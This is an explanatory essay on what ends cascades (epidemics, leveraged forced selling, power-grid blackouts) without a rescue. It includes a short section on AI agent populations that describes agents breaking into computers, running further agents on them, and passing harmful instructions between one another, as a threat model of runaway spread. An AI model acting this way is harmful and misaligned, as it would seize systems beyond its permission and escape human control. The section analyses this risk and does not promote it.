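# What Stops Cascades Without a State Rescue, and Whether AI Agent Populations Would Stop the Same Way

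## What a cascade is and what counts as stopping by itself

A cascade is a process in which each failure, sale or infection makes further ones more likely. Epidemics are the longest-studied case, but there are many others. An overloaded power line drops out and its load shifts to neighbouring lines. A fund sells shares to repay a lender, and the lower price forces other funds to sell. A computer worm takes over a machine and uses it to attack more machines. The August 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America was a cascade. By most accounts, the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour, was one too.

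All of these ended, or at least stopped growing, and in many such cases no government stepped in. They are a useful guide only if we know what ended them. If a cascade stopped because it hit a limit, its size reflects that limit and is poor evidence of how much damage a cascade without that limit would do.

In *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, Arinaminpathy and McLean (2009) modelled the same problem in animal viruses that occasionally infect a person and usually spread no further. In one simulated run, the virus needed several mutations together before it could spread well between people. It failed 6,173 times before one introduction took off, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks exceeded two cases, so there was almost no warning. A longer record would hardly help, because a virus with a 0.7% chance of taking off at each introduction still has an even chance of failing 100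 times in a row. No number of failures brings the estimated chance down to zero. The virus that finally spread had also changed, so it was no longer the one that had failed thousands of times. Past cascades that ended by themselves are similarly weak evidence about the next one if it differs in whatever ended them.

### The reproduction number

A cascade needs fuel to continue, such as positions bought with borrowed money, electrical load that has to go somewhere, or machines with an unpatched flaw. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new events that one event causes. A cascade can grow when R is above 1 and dies out when R is below 1.

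In the simplest epidemic model, described in the survey *Stochastic epidemic models* (Britton, 2009), R starts at λ/γ, where λ is the rate at which an infected person makes contacts close enough to infect and γ is the rate of recovery. This starting value, written R0, is 1.5 if an infected person makes an average of 1.5 such contacts while ill. Later, some contacts are with people who have already been infected, so the current value is R = (λ/γ)·s, where s is the fraction of the population not yet infected.

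Early in a cascade, contacts almost never reach the same target twice, so the cascade behaves as a branching process, in which each event independently produces a random number of successors with mean R. One trigger causes R further events on average, those cause R² more, and so on. Counting the trigger, the expected total is 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below 1. That is 2 events at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9.

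Cascade sizes vary widely around these averages, particularly when R is close to 1. If the number of successors per event follows a Poisson distribution (the usual choice for counts of independent rare events), the standard deviation of cascade size is 2 events at R = 0.5 and 30 at R = 0.9. At R = 0.9, about 41% of triggers cause nothing, while roughly one in 200 sets off more than 200 events. Even the largest of these cascades end without help, which is why power engineers use the model. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) assumes R is below 1 for blackouts, so the outages always die out eventually. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) discusses a conjecture by Carreras and colleagues that grids drift towards R = 1, where the model produces blackouts of every size, though nobody has a clear account of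 how the drift would work.

When R is above 1, a large cascade is possible but not certain. In the standard version of Britton's model, one infected person fails to start a major epidemic with probability 1/R0, or two times in three when R0 is 1.5. He simulated 10,000 such epidemics in a community of 1,000 people, and 67.8% fizzled out. The rest clustered around 583 cases, with a clear gap between the two groups. A cascade that fizzled is therefore weak evidence that R was below 1, since it may have stopped by chance.

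### What "it burned out" can mean

The branching process ignores the fact that targets run out. For a spread that uses them up, Kermack and McKendrick's epidemic model of 1927 leads to an equation for the fraction z that the spread has reached by the time it ends:

z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

If a fraction z of the population catches the disease, each person faces a total infection pressure of R0·z over the whole epidemic. The chance of escaping that pressure is exp(−R0·z), and in a large population this must equal the fraction who did escape, 1 − z. Besides z = 0, the equation has one positive solution whenever R0 is above 1. That solution is about 58% for R0 = 1.5 and about 94% for R0 = 3.

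Both of those epidemics burn out, meaning the disease disappears without anyone intervening. With R0 = 3, it disappears because only 6% of the population is left uninfected, which brings R down to about 0.18. "Burned out" describes why the spread ended, which can happen after nearly everything that could be lost has been lost.

Part of the loss comes after the turning point. R falls to 1 when the uninfected fraction of the population has dropped to 1/R0, but by then many people are infectious, and each still infects slightly less than one other person on average. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* that this late phase can infect up to 29.8% of the population, with the maximum at R0 of about 2.15. At R0 = 1.5, the epidemic turns after infecting a third of the population, then infects another quarter. Making a third of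 the population immune beforehand, for example by vaccination, would have prevented a major epidemic.

The 58% and 94% are upper-end figures. They assume that everyone is equally susceptible and mixes with everyone else. *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations* (2026) proves that, for a given average susceptibility, the final size is largest when everyone is equally susceptible. When susceptibility varies, the disease reaches the most susceptible people early, and those who remain are harder to infect.

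Real epidemics that ran with little interference are rare, but Nguyen and colleagues found a usable one in the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil. R there began at about 2.3. When it first fell to 1, in late April 2020, around 36% of residents had caught the virus, and another 30% caught it by mid-August. The model predicts 29% for that late phase, and they present the comparison as a rough check. The close match overstates how well the model fits the whole wave. With R0 = 2.3, the same equations put the turning point at about 57% of the population and the final size at about 86%, against 36% and 66% in the data, so something besides a shortage of people left to infect had pulled R down by April.

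### Ways of stopping

The formula R = (λ/γ)·s also shows how the ways of stopping differ. Running out of fuel lowers s. Separation leaves s unchanged in the part still connected to the trouble, which may burn completely, but keeps the cascade from reaching the rest. Delay lowers λ/γ. If R0 is 1.5 and something slows the spread by a third while the recovery rate stays the same, R drops to 1 with hardly any fuel used.

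| How the cascade stops | What happens | Does it count as natural? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel runs out | Too few targets remain to keep R at 1 or above | Yes |
| Separation | The failing part loses its connection to the rest, or never had one | Yes, unless a device made the cut |
| Delay | Events come slowly enough for balance to return | Yes |
| Built-in stop | A relay or trading pause, installed beforehand, acts automatically | No, though nobody decides anything during the event |
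| Deliberate private act | Owners, lenders or engineers decide to halt it, at their own expense | No |
| Rescue | A state or central bank supplies money, guarantees or emergency powers | No |

A natural stop is one caused by the state of the system, not by anyone's decision during the event. Built-in stops, such as relays, have their own row because they carry over to new cases differently. A shortage of fuel will limit any cascade that burns the same fuel, while a relay limits only the cascades that pass through it, and only if someone foresaw the trouble, paid for the relay and set it correctly.

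The hardest cases to classify are those in which many people change their behaviour, each for private reasons. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, fitted epidemic models to COVID-19 deaths in 19 American states and the District of Columbia between March and July 2020. Models in which transmission dropped as deaths rose outperformed the standard model in at least 18 of the 20 places. Without that feedback, the standard model underestimated R0 and overestimated the final size of the epidemic. So the spread slowed while many people could still be infected, probably because people changed their behaviour.

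Whether that was a natural stop depends on whose behaviour it was. If shoppers stayed at home to avoid catching the virus, the effect is natural on the definition above, because they were not trying to halt the epidemic. Governors who closed schools were trying to halt it. The models cannot separate the two effects, because transmission in them falls as deaths rise, whatever the cause. The same question arises in markets. An investor who buys in a crash because shares look cheap is after a profit, while a group of banks that pools money to support prices has decided to stop the fall. The distinction is even less clear if the banks acted only because they expected the central bank to support them.

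### Three tests

There is usually no direct evidence of whether a cascade would have ended had nobody acted, because we can observe only what happened when people did act. Timing provides indirect evidence, as do comparable cases in which nobody acted, where they exist. If R had already dropped below 1 before anyone intervened, the intervention shortened the tail and perhaps reduced the damage, but did not cause the decline.

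The loss before a cascade stopped needs to be measured as a share of what was vulnerable. An outbreak that infected ten thousand machines could plausibly have ended because it ran out of targets if twelve thousand were vulnerable, but not if ten million were.

A cascade that has levelled off, neither growing nor disappearing, is easy to mistake for one that has ended. Such plateaus tend to appear where something replenishes the supply of those the cascade can still reach. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence*, a modelling study of infections in wild mammals, distinguishes diseases that never take off, those that burn out after the first wave, and those that fade away only after settling in. A disease is less likely to vanish when births replace immune animals with susceptible ones faster, and when the population is large. Caution alone may also produce a plateau. *Simulation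 applications to support teaching and research in epidemiological dynamics* reports that distancing which people tighten as cases rise lowers an epidemic's peak considerably but does little to end the epidemic or change the level at which it settles. In Manaus, R hovered around 1 until mid-August, then began to climb again.

A cascade can pass some of the tests and fail others. The epidemic with R0 = 3 ends without help and stays ended, but only after infecting 94% of the population.

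### Four readings of the record

One view is that cascades stop without anyone intervening, because each event uses up some of what the next one needs and so R has to fall. Forced selling, for example, would end when the debt behind it is gone. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't settle how much the cascade destroys before it stops, or whether what it used up will be replenished.

A competing explanation is that the system's structure and physical slowness stop most cascades long before they run out of fuel. For example, a grid may split into pieces, or a market may have only weak links to its neighbours. Cascades that stopped with most of their fuel left would be evidence for this. Skeptics suspect that these barriers hold against ordinary shocks but fail in extraordinary ones, which matter most.

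Others accept that both mechanisms stop small cascades but deny that they stop large ones. They think only intervention has ended the great financial crises, and that the many panics that subsided unaided are what one would expect if cascades usually die out early. This view is hard to test because modern governments nearly always intervene in a large crisis, which leaves few cases without intervention to compare with.

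The newest view concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions over many steps with little human direction. An agent that breaks into a computer can run another agent on it, and the new agent can help break into the next computer, so the cascade would gain resources as it grew. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model such a population as a balance of additions and losses. When the agents cooperate, the model can have a threshold below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even if no single agent becomes more capable. The growth term assumes that computing power and stolen credentials do not become scarce over the range they model, and they note that if these did, the term would have to change with population size. The model therefore describes how a cascade could take off but not what would end it.

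Other work from the same year still accounts for the older limits. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which measured how harmful instructions pass between agents in simulated groups, notes that R falls as fewer uninfected agents remain. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists finite capacity among the factors that shift the threshold for a large cascade, and treats R0 as something to estimate separately for each deployment. The disagreement is about whether agents could add fuel faster than they used it up, and for how long.

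## The view that forced selling ends when the debt behind it is gone

An old idea in finance is that a cascade of forced selling uses up the debt that drives it. People who borrowed to buy shares, houses or farmland may have to sell when prices fall or when lenders want their money back. Each sale repays some of the debt, so lenders can force fewer sales afterwards. On this view, prices stop falling once the weakest borrowers have sold out, and a rescue only delays this.

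The best-known statement of this view comes from Andrew Mellon, who was US Treasury Secretary when the stock market crashed in October 1929. We have his words second-hand from *The Memoirs of Herbert Hoover* (Hoover, 1952), by the president who rejected his advice. Hoover gives Mellon's formula as "Liquidate labor, liquidate stocks, liquidate the farmers, liquidate real estate." Mellon thought even a panic was useful because it would "purge the rottenness out of the system". He expected the buyers to be "enterprising people" who would "pick up the wrecks from less competent people." Hoover adds that Mellon was generous and believed his course would cause less suffering.

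Mellon's evidence was the depression of the 1870s. He told Hoover that lenders had foreclosed on tens of thousands of farms, almost all the railroads had gone into receivership, and few banks had come through unscathed. Then, while Mellon's father was visiting England, steel orders began pouring in to closed furnaces, and within twelve months the economy was running at full speed. Hoover replied that much of the suffering had been preventable and that the country had changed. Americans had been "75 per cent an agricultural people" in the 1870s, compared with 30% in his own time, and many of the unemployed had gone back to relatives on farms that largely supported themselves. Farms would be able to take in far fewer of the unemployed the next time.

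Economists often attribute the same view to Joseph Schumpeter and Friedrich Hayek, but neither fits it as neatly as Mellon does in Hoover's recollection. In *More Musings on “Monetary Economics”*, published by Equitable Growth, the economist Brad DeLong summarises Schumpeter as believing that an economy needs downturns and bankruptcies to free workers and capital for better uses. DeLong calls this belief mistaken but admires much of the rest of Schumpeter's thought. *Business cycles, growth and economic policy* (Dal Pont Legrand and Hagemann, 2016) argues that Schumpeter's positions on practical questions were much more nuanced than his reputation suggests. *Did Hayek and Robbins Deepen the Great Depression?* disputes the charge that Hayek and his colleague Lionel Robbins supplied the theory behind the Federal Reserve's passivity. Both questioned whether governments should push prices back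 up to a level that Hayek and Robbins considered unsustainable, but their theory did not recommend standing by during a sharp general fall in prices (deflation).

Modern versions drop the moral language. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) covers seven crypto-market crashes and lists a "leverage flush" as the trigger for the one in December 2024. The phrase reflects the same theory, in which traders forced to sell by a lender or exchange ignore price, so prices fall too far and recover when those traders have nothing left to sell.

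### The selling loop

Suppose a fund holds assets worth A and keeps its leverage at L, so that its own money is A/L and it has borrowed the rest. If prices fall by a fraction x, the fund loses A·x, and the whole loss comes out of its own money, which shrinks to A/L − A·x. At leverage L it can now hold only L times that amount, or A − L·A·x. It still holds A − A·x, so it has to sell the difference:

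sales = (L − 1)·A·x

With assets of 100 and leverage of 10, a 1% fall in prices forces the fund to sell 9.

If each unit sold lowers the price by a fraction m, these sales cause a further fall of (L − 1)·A·m·x. Dividing that by the original fall x gives the loop's multiplier:

g = (L − 1)·A·m

Like the reproduction number, g has a critical value of 1. If L = 10 and m = 0.05%, then g is 0.45 when A is 100. An initial fall of x grows to at most x/(1 − g), so a 1% fall becomes at most about 1.8%. When A is 300, g is 1.35, and each round of selling is larger than the one before. A can stand for one fund or for many funds that hold the same assets.

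The formula also reflects the liquidationist's argument, because selling shrinks A and so lowers g. With these numbers, g drops below 1 once A is below about 222. The table follows a fund that starts at 300 after an initial price fall of 1%.

| Round | Assets at the start | g | Price falls by | Fund then sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.35 | 1.00% | 27 |
| 2 | 270 | 1.22 | 1.35% | 33 |
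| 3 | 234 | 1.05 | 1.64% | 34 |
| 4 | 195 | 0.88 | 1.72% | 30 |
| 5 | 162 | 0.73 | 1.51% | 22 |
| 6 | 137 | 0.62 | 1.10% | 14 |
| All later rounds | 122, shrinking to 105 | 0.55 and falling | 1.42% in total | 15 |

The selling peaks in the third round and then declines without outside help. But 81 of the 175 the fund sells in total are sold after the loop has become stable, for the same reason that an epidemic keeps infecting people after R falls to 1. The fund ends up at less than half the size it was when the loop first became stable. By then the price has fallen by just over 9%, and the fund's own money has fallen from 30 to about 10.5.

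In a real crash, m and L change. Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen described in 2009 how an asset can become harder to sell and harder to borrow against at the same time, which they called a liquidity spiral. As buyers withdraw, m rises. Garcia Seuma found that sales of bitcoin contracts on the exchange Binance moved prices 1.2 to 3.5 times as much as usual during each of the seven crashes he studied. If m rises 3.5-fold in the example, g for the fund with assets of 100 rises from 0.45 to about 1.6, and the safe size drops from 222 to about 63.

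Lenders also require borrowers to put up more of their own money when prices become volatile. If they cut the leverage limit from 10 to 8 for the fund with 300, it has to sell 60 at once, even though the price has not yet moved, and those sales push the price down by 3%. The loop is then weaker, with g at 0.84, but it starts from a fall three times as large.

A fund can't sell more than it owns, so even these spirals end, but they may end only when the fund has almost nothing left. Also, m has to represent everyone on the other side of the trade. Finding out whether the debt runs out before buyers arrive requires looking at particular crashes.

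### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several of the most consistently successful hedge funds in the United States suffered record losses. They used statistical models to choose shares, buying some and betting against an equal value of others, so movements of the whole market should have cancelled out. The American stock market rose on 7 and 8 August while these funds were losing heavily. According to press reports, they had lost between 5% and 30% so far that month.

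The funds do not publish their positions, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of the same type that buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and bets against the best. They assumed $8 of positions, counting both sides, for every $1 of the fund's own money. The simulated fund lost 4.6% on 7 August, 11.3% on 8 August and 11.4% on 9 August, then gained 23.7% on 10 August. For a fund that kept following the strategy all week, the daily returns add up to a loss of only 1.7%.

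Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds sold in a hurry, perhaps because lenders were demanding cash to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Other funds used similar models and owned the same shares, so they lost money too and cut their positions, which deepened the losses. In their follow-up, *What happened to the quants in August 2007? Evidence from factors and transactions data*, they used records of individual trades to date two bursts of selling, one lasting 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and the other running from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also infer that market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, began withdrawing capital on 8 August. In the loop, this means m rose just as the selling spread.

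Nobody outside the funds knows how much they still held when the losses stopped, but the simulation allows a rough estimate. By the evening of 9 August, the simulated fund had lost a quarter of its own money, so restoring its leverage to 8 to 1 would have meant cutting its positions by about a quarter, leaving three-quarters in place. Some funds surely cut more than that, but the follow-up also finds signs that the unwinding had begun in July and went on until the end of 2007. The evidence therefore suggests that the rush ended well before the funds ran out of positions to unwind. The fund that started the rush may have finished selling, though, which would fit the liquidationist view on a small scale.

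Khandani and Lo suggest two groups that may have bought on 10 August. Surviving funds would have seen unusually strong signals to buy, since their strategies bet on prices returning to normal. Investors with fresh money may also have noticed that prices had moved for no good reason. Both explanations could be true, but the specific buyers are unnamed. Funds that had sold on 8 and 9 August missed part of the rebound, and the gains went to people who could afford to hold or buy, much as Mellon would have predicted.

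August 2007 is not a clean case of a market left alone, because European and American central banks put cash into money markets during the same week. They were responding to trouble in mortgage lending, and the money did not go to these funds.

### October 2025

The evidence is much better for the crypto crash of 10–11 October 2025. It happened largely in perpetual futures, contracts without an expiry date that let traders bet on a price while putting up only a small deposit. A trader who deposits $1,000 to hold a $10,000 bet on a rising price loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10%. Exchanges therefore close losing positions automatically, and *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes this as what keeps the exchanges solvent. Closing such a bet means selling, which pushes the price down towards the level at which the next trader's deposit runs out.

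The trigger was an unscheduled announcement of 100% American tariffs on Chinese imports. According to Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts within a few hours. That was roughly ten times the size of any earlier episode.

The exchange Hyperliquid makes every position and forced sale public, which allowed Garcia Seuma to measure the loop while it was running. He multiplied the price impact of each dollar sold by the dollars the exchange would have to sell for a given percentage fall. This product is g, with the exchange's records in place of (L − 1)·A. His best estimates lay between 0.1 and 0.2 throughout the crash, which means the feedback added only about 11% to 25% to the selling that the original shock caused. The crash was so large because a large shock hit many borrowed positions while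 buyers were withdrawing.

Many leveraged positions stayed open. The total value of open contracts fell by 45% to 70% on Hyperliquid and by about 25% for bitcoin contracts on Binance. Yet 88% of the forced selling on Hyperliquid came within the first thirty minutes.

The exchange's backstop, a facility that takes over failing positions directly, absorbed 63% of those sales, so they never reached ordinary buyers. Garcia Seuma credits it with lowering the multiplier at the worst moment. Hyperliquid also resorted to auto-deleveraging, in which the exchange closes winning traders' positions when the losers' deposits cannot cover what they owe. Closing a bet on falling prices means buying, so the exchange was matching forced sellers with forced buyers. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts about $2.05 billion of such closures on 10 October, with the main episode running from 21:16 to 21:21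 UTC.

Other large exchanges, including Binance, also used auto-deleveraging that night. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that crypto exchanges do this because they usually cannot collect from anonymous customers later, so they have to settle leftover losses by rule on the spot. Clearing houses in traditional markets can share those losses among their surviving members. The exchanges' built-in rules ended the crash without public money, but in a market without them, the same selling would have needed willing buyers.

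Garcia Seuma's result comes from a single-author preprint and covers one exchange. Prices on Hyperliquid also respond to sales elsewhere, and Binance no longer publishes detailed records of forced sales, so the multiplier for the whole market could have been higher. The formula also failed a test he set for it on earlier data. If it were right, amplification of the initial selling should have risen in proportion to the multiplier, with a slope of 1. He found slopes of −0.24 and −0.15, statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the test had at least a 95% chance of detecting a true slope of 1. One reason is that when sales moved prices a lot, fewer positions tended to be close to forced closure, so these effects offset each other. The selling loop explains why a large stock of borrowed positions is dangerous, but it does not reliably predict how bad a particular crash will be.

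### 1929–33, when selling raised the debt

In both of these crashes, the sellers were a small part of the economy and somebody outside the loop had money. The American economist Irving Fisher thought the Great Depression was different in this respect. *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (Fisher, 1933) starts where Mellon does, with people who owe too much and begin to sell. As they repay their bank loans, bank deposits shrink, and deposits are most of what people use as money. With less money in circulation, the prices of goods in general fall, so every dollar still owed takes more work to earn.

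Fisher wrote that "the more the debtors pay, the more they owe." He estimated that by March 1933 repayment and default had cut American debts by about 20%, while the buying power of a dollar had risen by about 75%. The real burden of debt had therefore grown by about 40% (0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4) after more than three years of liquidation. For example, a farmer who owes $1,000 when wheat sells at $1 a bushel owes the equivalent of 1,000 bushels. If he pays off a fifth of the debt while the dollar comes to buy 75% more wheat, he needs 1,400 bushels to pay the remaining $800.

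Liquidation increases the real burden of debt whenever prices fall by a larger proportion than debts do. If a dollar buys 75% more, prices have fallen by about 43%, more than twice the percentage fall in debts.

Fisher thought that only some slumps work this way. If debts are moderate to begin with, he wrote, liquidation reduces them faster than prices fall, and the economy rights itself like a rocking boat. He therefore accepted something close to Mellon's view for ordinary slumps, but thought it failed when debts were above a threshold. The selling loop also has a threshold, at 1, but the fund's own sales bring the loop back below it because the buyers are outsiders whose finances stay sound. In Fisher's depression, falling prices also cut the income of farmers and firms that had borrowed prudently, and some of them become forced sellers too.

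Even then the process ends naturally, but Fisher thought it would do so "only after almost universal bankruptcy". If repayment cannot reduce the debt burden, default has to do it by cancelling debts that nobody can pay. He expected savings banks, life insurance companies, railways, cities and states to fail next, and the federal government eventually to become unable to pay its bills without printing money. Several of these institutions had savings to invest, and if they had failed, few enterprising people would have had the means to buy what was left of the bankrupt businesses.

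Prices and business turned up after Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933 and set out to raise the price level. Fisher rejected the claim that the country had reached the bottom anyway, writing that its supporters had offered no evidence and that if they were right, "my analysis must be woefully wrong." The best argument against the claim is his own estimate that the debt burden was 40% heavier at the turning point, when it should have been lighter if the economy had recovered by working off its debts. But he was writing within months of the events, his national debt totals were estimates, and the government had changed several policies at once.

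Hoover put the bottom earlier, in June 1932, and blamed the relapse on public fear of what Roosevelt would do. That date is weak support for the liquidationists, because Hoover credited the upturn to measures his administration had forced through Congress, and Fisher credited it to bond purchases by the Federal Reserve. Hoover also claimed that the economy had been recovering on its own strength in early 1931, until the financial collapse in Europe. That is the closest his account comes to evidence for a natural bottom, but his government had by then been intervening for more than a year.

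Mellon's defenders can fairly say that nobody followed his advice. Hoover, quoted in Mises Daily, boasted of having refused to listen to "the bitter-end liquidationists". The depression of the 1870s is a better test, since Hoover says that earlier presidents let such crises run their course, with a few helpful gestures at most. That depression did end, but by Mellon's description it ended after mass foreclosures and the failure of most of the railroads, which is close to what Fisher predicted.

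### Does reflation only postpone the losses?

Fisher's remedy was reflation, in which the authorities would raise prices to the average level at which people had taken on their existing debts and then hold them there. Liquidationists reply that the losses have already happened. Money spent on a railway nobody needs is gone at any price level, and raising prices keeps the railway's owners in business a little longer and encourages the next round of reckless lending. Hayek and Robbins's doubt strengthens this reply, since the price level Fisher wanted to restore was partly a product of the boom.

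The reply is right about bad investments. Fisher conceded that a stable dollar would be no panacea and that people could still borrow too much or build too many factories. But the farmer who owes 1,400 bushels instead of 800 made no bad investment. The extra 600 bushels, more than 40% of what he now owes, come entirely from the fall in prices. If wheat goes back to $1, those extra bushels disappear and the lender still gets back the buying power he lent. This doesn't postpone a loss, because the money was never wasted.

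The dispute is over how much of the damage came from bad investments and how much from falling prices. Fisher's national figures have the same proportions as the farmer's, which suggests that over 40% of the real debt burden of March 1933 was avoidable, and avoidable earlier at less cost. He proposed checking whether depressions spread among countries whose currencies are tied to the same falling price level and largely spare countries that keep prices steady. His one example was Sweden, which had kept its price level within 2% of its target for nearly two years. If the trouble lay mainly in bad investments, stable prices should have made little difference to how badly a country suffered.

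## The view that blackouts stop where the grid splits, sheds load or has inertia

Fisher's example of a country that largely escaped the Depression was Sweden, whose prices no longer fell with those of other countries. Parts of a power grid can separate physically. When a failure spreads through a grid, automatic switches open within seconds, and the blackout usually stops with most of the wider network still running. On this view, three things explain where it stops. The grid breaks into parts that no longer exchange power (islanding), relays cut off some customers so that the rest can stay on (load shedding), and heavy spinning machines slow the change in the grid's frequency long enough for the relays to work (inertia). All three can act long before every customer has lost power.

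### How one failure causes the next

*August 14th Blackout* (2004), the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official inquiry into the 2003 blackout, explains that alternating current divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, or opposition to the current. Operators therefore cannot choose which line carries the power. When a line trips (its circuit breakers open), its power moves at once to the remaining paths, whether or not they have the capacity to carry it.

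Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 400 MW, carry 900 MW into a city, or 300 MW each. If one trips, the other two must carry 450 MW each, which is above their limit. When the second trips, the last line must carry all 900 MW. A set of n identical lines can lose one safely only if each carries no more than (n − 1)/n of its limit, which is about 67% for three lines and 90% for ten. Cutting off 100 MW of customers right after the first trip would stop the cascade, but after the second trip it would take a cut of 500 MW.

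The north-eastern blackout of November 1965 began much like this. Five lines ran north towards Toronto from a generating plant in Ontario. One had a relay set at 375 MW, which the operators did not know, and the relay opened the line. The other four tripped within 2.5 seconds, and the resulting power swings blacked out an area with 30 million people.

Generation and demand also have to match from second to second, because a grid stores almost no electricity. All the large generators in a grid turn in step, at a speed that sets the frequency of the current, 60 cycles per second (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When customers draw more power than the generators produce, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Running at the wrong speed can damage turbine blades, so relays disconnect generators when the frequency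 gets too low, at around 57.5 Hz in North America. Each disconnection protects that generator but worsens the shortage for those still connected.

### 14 August 2003

Lines in north-eastern Ohio began to fail at 15:05 that afternoon, the first of them because they touched trees that the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed. For an hour the grid settled again after each loss. At 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line tripped, cutting the main high-voltage route into northern Ohio from the south-east. Its relay disconnected it because the overload, with its high current and low voltage, resembled a distant short circuit, although the line had no fault.

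Three minutes later, more lines tripped in Ohio, then across Michigan. At 16:10:38 the last high-voltage line between Cleveland and Pennsylvania opened. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could now draw power only from the far side of Lake Erie, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW. The surge ran through Pennsylvania, New Jersey, New York and Ontario. Within seven seconds, relays had opened the remaining alternating-current lines between the north-east and the rest of the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers the eastern two-thirds of the continental United States and much of Canada. The north-eastern part then broke into smaller islands, and the cascade was over by 16:13. It had shut down at least 508 generating units and cut off 61,800 MW of load in an area with about 50 million people.

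The Task Force gave several reasons why the cascade went no further. Voltage and current swings weaken with distance until they no longer trip relays. Dense high-voltage networks absorb swings better, as expected when many parallel lines share the flow. The cascade ran through western Ohio and up through Michigan, where lines were fewest, and stopped at the 500-kV network of the mid-Atlantic operator PJM and the 765-kV network of the utility AEP. PJM, New York and New England had also kept voltages high to prepare for a hot afternoon, which gave them more room to absorb a shock.

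New York separated from Pennsylvania along lines 177 and 207 miles long. Long lines have high impedance, which makes their relays more likely to respond to a power swing, so these lines tripped early and shielded PJM from part of what followed. Québec was almost unaffected because it exchanges power with its neighbours over direct-current links, which do not pass on frequency swings.

These stops fall into different categories. The fading of a disturbance with distance is a natural stop. The separation is a built-in stop because relays opened the lines, with no operator taking part. However, the relays' owners had installed them to protect equipment and had not planned where the grid would divide, which was determined by the network's weak points.

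The blackout also stopped when it still had most of the grid left to spread to. The affected area had about 10% of the Eastern Interconnection's load, and the areas to the south and west mostly kept running. Unlike the north-east, they briefly had too much generation, because some 3,700 MW that had been feeding the north-east no longer had customers there, and the frequency was 60.3 Hz.

### The islands that survived

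Inside the separated area, the outcome depended mainly on how much generation each piece had kept.

| Island | Position as it formed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces | New England had been exporting about 600 MW to New York | Most of it stayed on |
| Western New York with a small part of Ontario | Large hydro stations and a link to Québec | Stayed on with about half its load |
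| Albany area | Small load, close to local generation | Stayed on |
| New York City, northern New Jersey and south-western Connecticut | Had been importing power | Shed 7,115 MW, then went dark |
| Most of Ontario | Still sending 2,500 MW to Michigan and Ohio | Shed 7,800 MW, then went dark |
| Cleveland | Little generation left | Shed about 1,750 MW, then went dark |

The regions that shed the most load did not fare best. Relays cut off 10,648 MW in New York State and 7,800 MW in Ontario, and most of both went dark, while in New England they cut off 1,098 MW and most of the region stayed on. Load shedding works by closing a gap between demand and supply, but in New York and Ontario the gap kept widening as the relays cut load. About 84% of the generators that tripped that afternoon did so after the islands had formed, many of them while load shedding was still going on. The Task Force found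 that some generators had tripped to protect themselves when conditions did not justify it, and that the owners of many others had not coordinated their settings with the region's load-shedding scheme.

Surviving islands also had trouble. In western New York, load shedding and the arrival of 2,300 MW of hydro generation from Ontario left more power than the remaining customers were using. The frequency rose to 63.4 Hz, which tripped nuclear plants. In New England, operators had to disconnect about 500 MW more load by hand over the next half-hour to keep voltages from collapsing. By then, events had slowed enough for people to intervene.

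The island in western New York served about 5,700 MW, and engineers used it as the base for restoring power in New York and Ontario. An island that survives therefore limits the damage both during the cascade and in the recovery.

### What inertia adds

The machines' stored energy sets how fast the frequency falls. Let S be their total rated power and H their inertia constant, which is the energy stored at normal speed divided by S. If H is 4 seconds, the rotating machines hold as much energy as they would produce in 4 seconds at full output. Energy rises with the square of speed, so at frequency f the store is H·S·(f/f0)², where f0 is the normal frequency. A mismatch ΔP, generation minus demand, changes the store at the rate ΔP. Near the normal frequency, this gives

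df/dt = f0·ΔP/(2·H·S)

With a shortage equal to 10% of S on a 50 Hz grid, the frequency falls by 0.625 Hz per second if H is 4 seconds and by 1.25 Hz per second if H is 2 seconds. If load shedding starts at 49 Hz, it begins after 1.6 seconds in the first case and 0.8 seconds in the second. European power stations normally have to stay connected down to 47.5 Hz, so the time between the start of load shedding and the point where generators may begin to disconnect also halves, from 2.4 seconds to 1.2. In practice the frequency falls more slowly than this, because many motors draw less power as it drops and reserve generators start to respond.

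Detroit had less time than that, because its frequency fell at 2 Hz per second after the area lost its links. On a 60 Hz grid with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, that rate implies a power shortage of about 27%. Load shedding in that region was set to start at 59.5 Hz and generator protection at around 57.5 Hz, so all the load shedding had to happen within about one second.

Inertia only slows the fall in frequency. It supplies some of the missing power for a few seconds, but the frequency keeps falling until operators or automatic equipment close the gap between supply and demand. The value of inertia is now debated because solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and do not add inertia by default. A grid with less inertia needs faster relays or batteries that respond within a fraction of a second.

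### Europe in 2006 and Iberia in 2025

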